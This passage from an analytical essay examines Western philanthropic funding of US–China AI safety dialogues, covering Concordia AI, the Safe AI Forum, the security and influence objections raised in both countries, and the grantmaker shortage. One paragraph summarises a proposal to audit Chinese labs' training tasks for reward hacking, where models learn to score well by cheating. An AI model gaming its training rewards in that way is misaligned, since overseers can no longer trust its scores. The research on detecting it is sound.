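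The host of the Cognitive Revolution reached a similar view after two weeks in China in July 2026. He found no equivalent of the American nonprofit sector, where a few people with an unpopular idea can persuade one rich donor to support them for years. The comparable researchers in China were mostly academics with ordinary university careers. These are one visitor's impressions, and he did not name the people he met, but his impressions are consistent with the count.

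China has plenty of charitable money. *Giving China 2024*, a report by Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the data firm Yishan, put donations to Chinese social organizations and Red Cross bodies at 151 billion yuan in 2023. Companies gave about 77 percent of it and individuals about 22 percent. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, or roughly $2 billion. That is more than ten times what Coefficient Giving's AI Governance & Policy team directed worldwide in 2025, though the report does not list AI safety separately. If even a small share of this money went to independent safety researchers, Corvino's description would be wrong. Such funding is less likely because most of the money comes from companies, which have little obvious reason to fund outsiders who might criticize their products or their partners' products.

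Concordia AI is a difficult case for Corvino's argument about the lack of domestic philanthropy. It calls itself independent, publishes regularly and employs people in two countries. If its money comes from Chinese donors or customers, an independent group can support itself in China, at least when it is as well connected as Concordia AI. If the money comes mainly from abroad, Concordia AI would fit his argument.

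In November 2026 the organizers of a newer Chinese AI safety community asked English-speaking readers for research partnerships and "investments/donations". Their paper, *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026), proposes placing staff inside Chinese AI companies to find flawed training tasks, which can teach a model to earn high scores by cheating. An investor could buy a stake in a company that offered this service, but a foreign foundation that wanted to donate would need to use one of the two routes under the Overseas NGO Law.

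Selling the service would avoid the problem of foreign donations, but CMLKevin and Sun give reasons to doubt that demand is strong. They estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. They report, based on conversations with employees, that project leaders prefer to have senior researchers make models more capable, and that companies see slowing development as too costly. They also report direct interest from Chinese AI companies, some of whose employees have taken their courses, but they do not mention a paying customer.

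## Criticisms of the funding and the replies

Hardly anyone has publicly criticized the grants to the Safe AI Forum. Most published criticism concerns contact between American and Chinese AI experts in general, or the funders' wider influence on AI policy. Some critics in each country think such contact helps the other country's government. People who favor the dialogues also complain, mainly that the meetings change little and that the field has too few grantmakers.

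### The American security objection

In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to AI safety. Politico reported the visit on November 18, and *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) summarized the report on the local news site SFist. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment.

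A critic could worry that engineers at a leading American company might reveal useful technical knowledge to visitors who advise Chinese government bodies and work with Chinese developers. A critic could also worry that the visitors might persuade the Americans to slow down, since Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng said the talks covered ways to coordinate a slowdown internationally. Maxwell reports no accusation of either kind against Concordia AI. In this account, the information went mainly to the Americans, who particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. Concordia AI had given such briefings before, presenting the 2023 edition of its annual report to more than a dozen organizations, including Google DeepMind and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. No public source names who paid for the 2026 trip.

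The fear of Chinese influence came up more openly that spring, when Senator Bernie Sanders invited the Chinese academics Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University to join a panel on AI risk on April 29. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country "set the global standard", according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous "fantasy".

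The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) went further and called the panel the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. The institute, which campaigns for American leadership in computing, points to Xue's post as a counsellor to China's State Council and to both scholars' many articles and interviews in Chinese state media. This is good evidence that they are close to the state, but it does not show that anyone directed what they said to Sanders. The institute does not object to all contact, since it accepts that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate over AI safety.

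Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading scientists from the two countries could do the same, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Xue told the panel that safety was an area of mutual interest because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Tse argues in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S* that believing China ignores safety gives Americans an excuse to race ahead recklessly. Tse heads Concordia AI and so has an interest in that argument, though China's recent policy documents give it some support.

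Members of Congress have made accusations about Chinese influence and AI, but these concern money with alleged Chinese links that reaches American activists, not the Western grants that pay for dialogues with Chinese scientists. *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid* (Nomani, 2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton urged the Justice Department to investigate an alleged campaign against American data centers, funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman based in Shanghai. *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reports that Representatives Jason Smith and John Moolenaar alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was using tax-exempt organizations in a similar campaign.

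No member of Congress is known to have commented on those grants, and some members want more contact with China. On September 24, 2026, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, asked Trump for stronger coordination with China on AI safety, including on testing and incident reporting.

The only known attack on the funders by a US official came in November 2025, when David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto czar, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor in the field. As evidence that the money had influenced opinion, Sacks compared polls in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The polls show a gap but not its cause. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI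 has enormous potential but also poses "unprecedented risks", and that the organization supports nonpartisan work to manage them (Roytburg 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* similarly attacks the people behind Anthropic and donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. It mainly objects that their money supports left-of-center causes and AI regulation in the United States. Donors have pledged but not yet spent about $37.8 billion of the $43 billion.

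Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment and supports dialogue, has given the most concrete argument about passing on useful knowledge. He told ChinaTalk that learning to test a model for a dangerous capability might indirectly help someone build that capability. The risk therefore depends on what people share. The published IDAIS statements contain general policy proposals, which would teach an engineer very little. A detailed workshop on testing models for biological weapons skills would be riskier. Little is publicly known about what participants discuss in closed sessions, so outsiders cannot fully assess the risk.

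Yaqi Li's prize essay in China Focus argues that Americans should treat unofficial dialogue as "intelligence, not concession", because it lets them see how Chinese thinking is changing. Li concedes that Western researchers cannot always tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving an independent view or a state message. An official message can still be useful if the listener does not mistake it for a private opinion.

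### The Chinese objection

Before the US and China resumed AI talks in September 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In a Bloomberg column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) traces this fear to Washington's use of "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls. Xi made a similar point in July, when he said the world must keep AI under human control but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

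American officials had met this suspicion before. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the Biden administration's proposals for AI safety talks "a cold shoulder", partly because it resented export controls. It later agreed to talk after deciding it had little to lose.

Yuyuan Tantian warned about talks between governments, but private dialogues could draw the same suspicion because Western donors pay for meetings where Chinese scientists endorse limits on AI. A Chinese critic could add that Open Philanthropy gave far more to CSET, which advises American policymakers.

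The best reply is that the IDAIS statements call for the same limits everywhere, including at the American companies with the most capable models. Chinese institutions also helped organize two of the meetings. But limits that apply to every country can still favor some over others. A fixed cap on capability would stop the leading country first, while a simultaneous freeze on development would preserve its lead. Whether a Chinese critic should worry therefore depends on details that the statements mostly leave open.

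Thorbecke recommends keeping safety talks separate from disputes over tariffs and chips, and quotes Sheehan's view that "self-interest" will drive each side's decisions on safety. Private funders can keep their own meetings separate from those disputes, but they cannot promise that Washington will do the same.

Other Chinese critics attack the funders directly. In November 2026 the business news site Huxiu republished a hostile series about Anthropic from an account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The third part, Huxiu's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026) ("The Great Gatsby"), describes the personal ties between Anthropic's founders and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2011 GiveWell and Good Ventures began the project that became Open Philanthropy. By about 2016 Karnofsky was sharing a house in San Francisco with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who later co-founded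 Anthropic, and he eventually married Daniela.

The article compares the community around them to a cult and to an Austrian racist sect of the early twentieth century. The friendships and the marriage are good evidence of close ties, but they do not support those comparisons. One of its examples also weakens its case. In 2012 Karnofsky publicly explained why he would not fund the Singularity Institute, an early organization concerned with AI risk, and Dario Amodei commented on a draft. The article is evidence of hostility toward the funders, but it is about Anthropic's history and has no direct bearing on the dialogues.

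Tallinn, one of the Safe AI Forum's main donors, led Anthropic's first major funding round in May 2021, which creates a possible conflict of interest. The round raised $124 million in total, but it is unclear how much of that Tallinn supplied, what he holds now, or how he answers the charge. In principle, he could profit if the dialogues slowed Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But the limits in the dialogues' statements would also restrict Anthropic, so the dialogues seem poorly suited to protecting an investment in it.

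The same question may soon matter more for Coefficient Giving, whose money has so far come mainly from a fortune made at Facebook. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls the organization "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and predicts that it will be one of two main channels for new donations from AI wealth. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects that wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic did so in November 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies will then depend on how much those companies are worth. No public record shows that Anthropic's staff have paid for meetings with Chinese scientists, but if they began to, the suspicion of a commercial motive would be harder to dismiss.

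### Whether the dialogues change anything

Criticism that the dialogues achieve little comes mostly from their supporters. Li argues in China Focus that the researchers who attend unofficial dialogues work largely separately from the analysts who brief Congress. Li cites the glossary of AI terms from the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua as an example. Li writes that the glossary is more precise than anything the US government has produced, but that there is no procedure for adding its definitions to American technical standards. Zeng also said at the Sanders panel that consensus was no longer enough and called for concrete measures that people can implement.

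Chinese policy has moved in the direction the IDAIS scientists wanted. In 2024 two bodies under China's internet regulator issued an AI safety framework that contained very little about extreme risks. The 2025 version had more on misuse and loss of control, Sheehan told ChinaTalk. According to Concordia AI, a third version had followed by September 2026, when the regulator also warned about loss of control and AI's use in biology.

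The 2025 and 2026 versions came after the scientists' Beijing statement of March 2024, but that does not show that the statement caused the shift. Sheehan, who follows these documents closely, attributes it largely to the technology and also to groups inside China that pushed the issue. People involved told him in September 2025 that safety was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it.

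The dialogues could have had an effect through their attendees. Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, leads a new working group on technical standards for AI safety, and his laboratory was a partner in the 2025 IDAIS meeting in Shanghai. But the laboratory already worked on safety, so the overlap is weak evidence that the meeting influenced the standards.

The evidence that international events in general can help is better. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Bletchley Park summit helped establish AI safety as a priority in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. The first IDAIS meeting took place just before that summit and could have had a similar but smaller effect, though the two effects would be hard to separate.

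The dialogues have given scientists access to officials. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese government officials. The IDAIS scientists signed their statement on the sidelines of the same conference, but neither event shows that an official changed a decision.

In Washington, Anthropic's briefings on Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, probably had a larger effect than the private dialogues. Gewirtz said the Trump administration had mocked AI safety until those briefings began. The U.S. and Chinese governments then held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The earlier private dialogues may have made the government dialogue easier to arrange, but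 no public evidence shows that they caused it.

The best candidate for an effect on company practice is the risk management framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but it is unclear whether the laboratory has ever delayed or changed a model because of it.

Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures that Thorbecke cites. Without a comparable earlier count, this figure doesn't show whether reporting has improved. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that the indices on its risk monitoring platform had risen severalfold. More capable models would raise such scores even if developers' safety work had improved, so the rise is not clear evidence of failure.

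Sheehan told ChinaTalk that he had very low expectations of a grand bargain or a hotline, and wanted working-level technical talks about how to test models for dangerous capabilities. He said Chinese developers are far behind American ones in such testing. In his view, this is because Chinese companies already have heavy regulatory duties and so do little voluntary testing, while American companies have had few duties and put more effort into it.

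He argued that Americans have a selfish reason to help, because better testing inside China makes everyone safer, even if Chinese models stay behind American ones. To limit the risk of teaching dangerous skills, he would share only fairly high-level information about test methods and leave each country to test its own models. A funder could measure the results of this work more easily than those of another joint statement, by counting how many Chinese developers test for a given risk before and after the exchange. A rise would not prove that the exchange caused it, but the funder would know whether practice had changed.

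### The shortage of grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's own staff provide the best evidence that it has too few grantmakers. In a public online discussion of the spring 2026 hiring round, they said that Good Ventures expected to give around $1 billion to AI work that year through Coefficient Giving. They expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and said that if they hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. They had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied, and they often hired fewer people than planned.

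One participant, who had sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, doubted that staffing was the problem and named five AI safety organizations that could each use another $10 million well. The participant argued that SFF's temporary evaluators distribute millions of dollars in a month or two, so Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same. The participant added that if this method did not work, SFF should stop using it.

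Coefficient Giving's staff replied that an organization can have room for more money because it wants a wider range of donors, its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, it has only recently become able to spend more, or its request is waiting for someone to investigate it. They also said that SFF mostly responds to applications, which takes far less staff time per dollar than recruiting people to start new projects.

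Participants also disagreed about how much experience applicants needed. Staff said that people straight out of university could do well as general grantmakers, but that specialists, such as a China expert, tended to need several years of work. The discussion did not otherwise directly address China, so the claim that a shortage of China specialists holds back grants there is a reasonable inference from a more general debate. Staff who are trying to attract applicants also have a reason to emphasize the shortage.

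How much China expertise a grant needs depends on the recipient. The main-track reviewers SFF named for the round that supported the Safe AI Forum included no known China specialist, but they were assessing a Western nonprofit that worked in English. A grant for researchers in Beijing would require someone who could read their work in Chinese, judge their independence and find a lawful way to pay them. Even if Coefficient Giving fills its China post, the specialist might reject most of the Chinese proposals because the law limits which groups can take the money.
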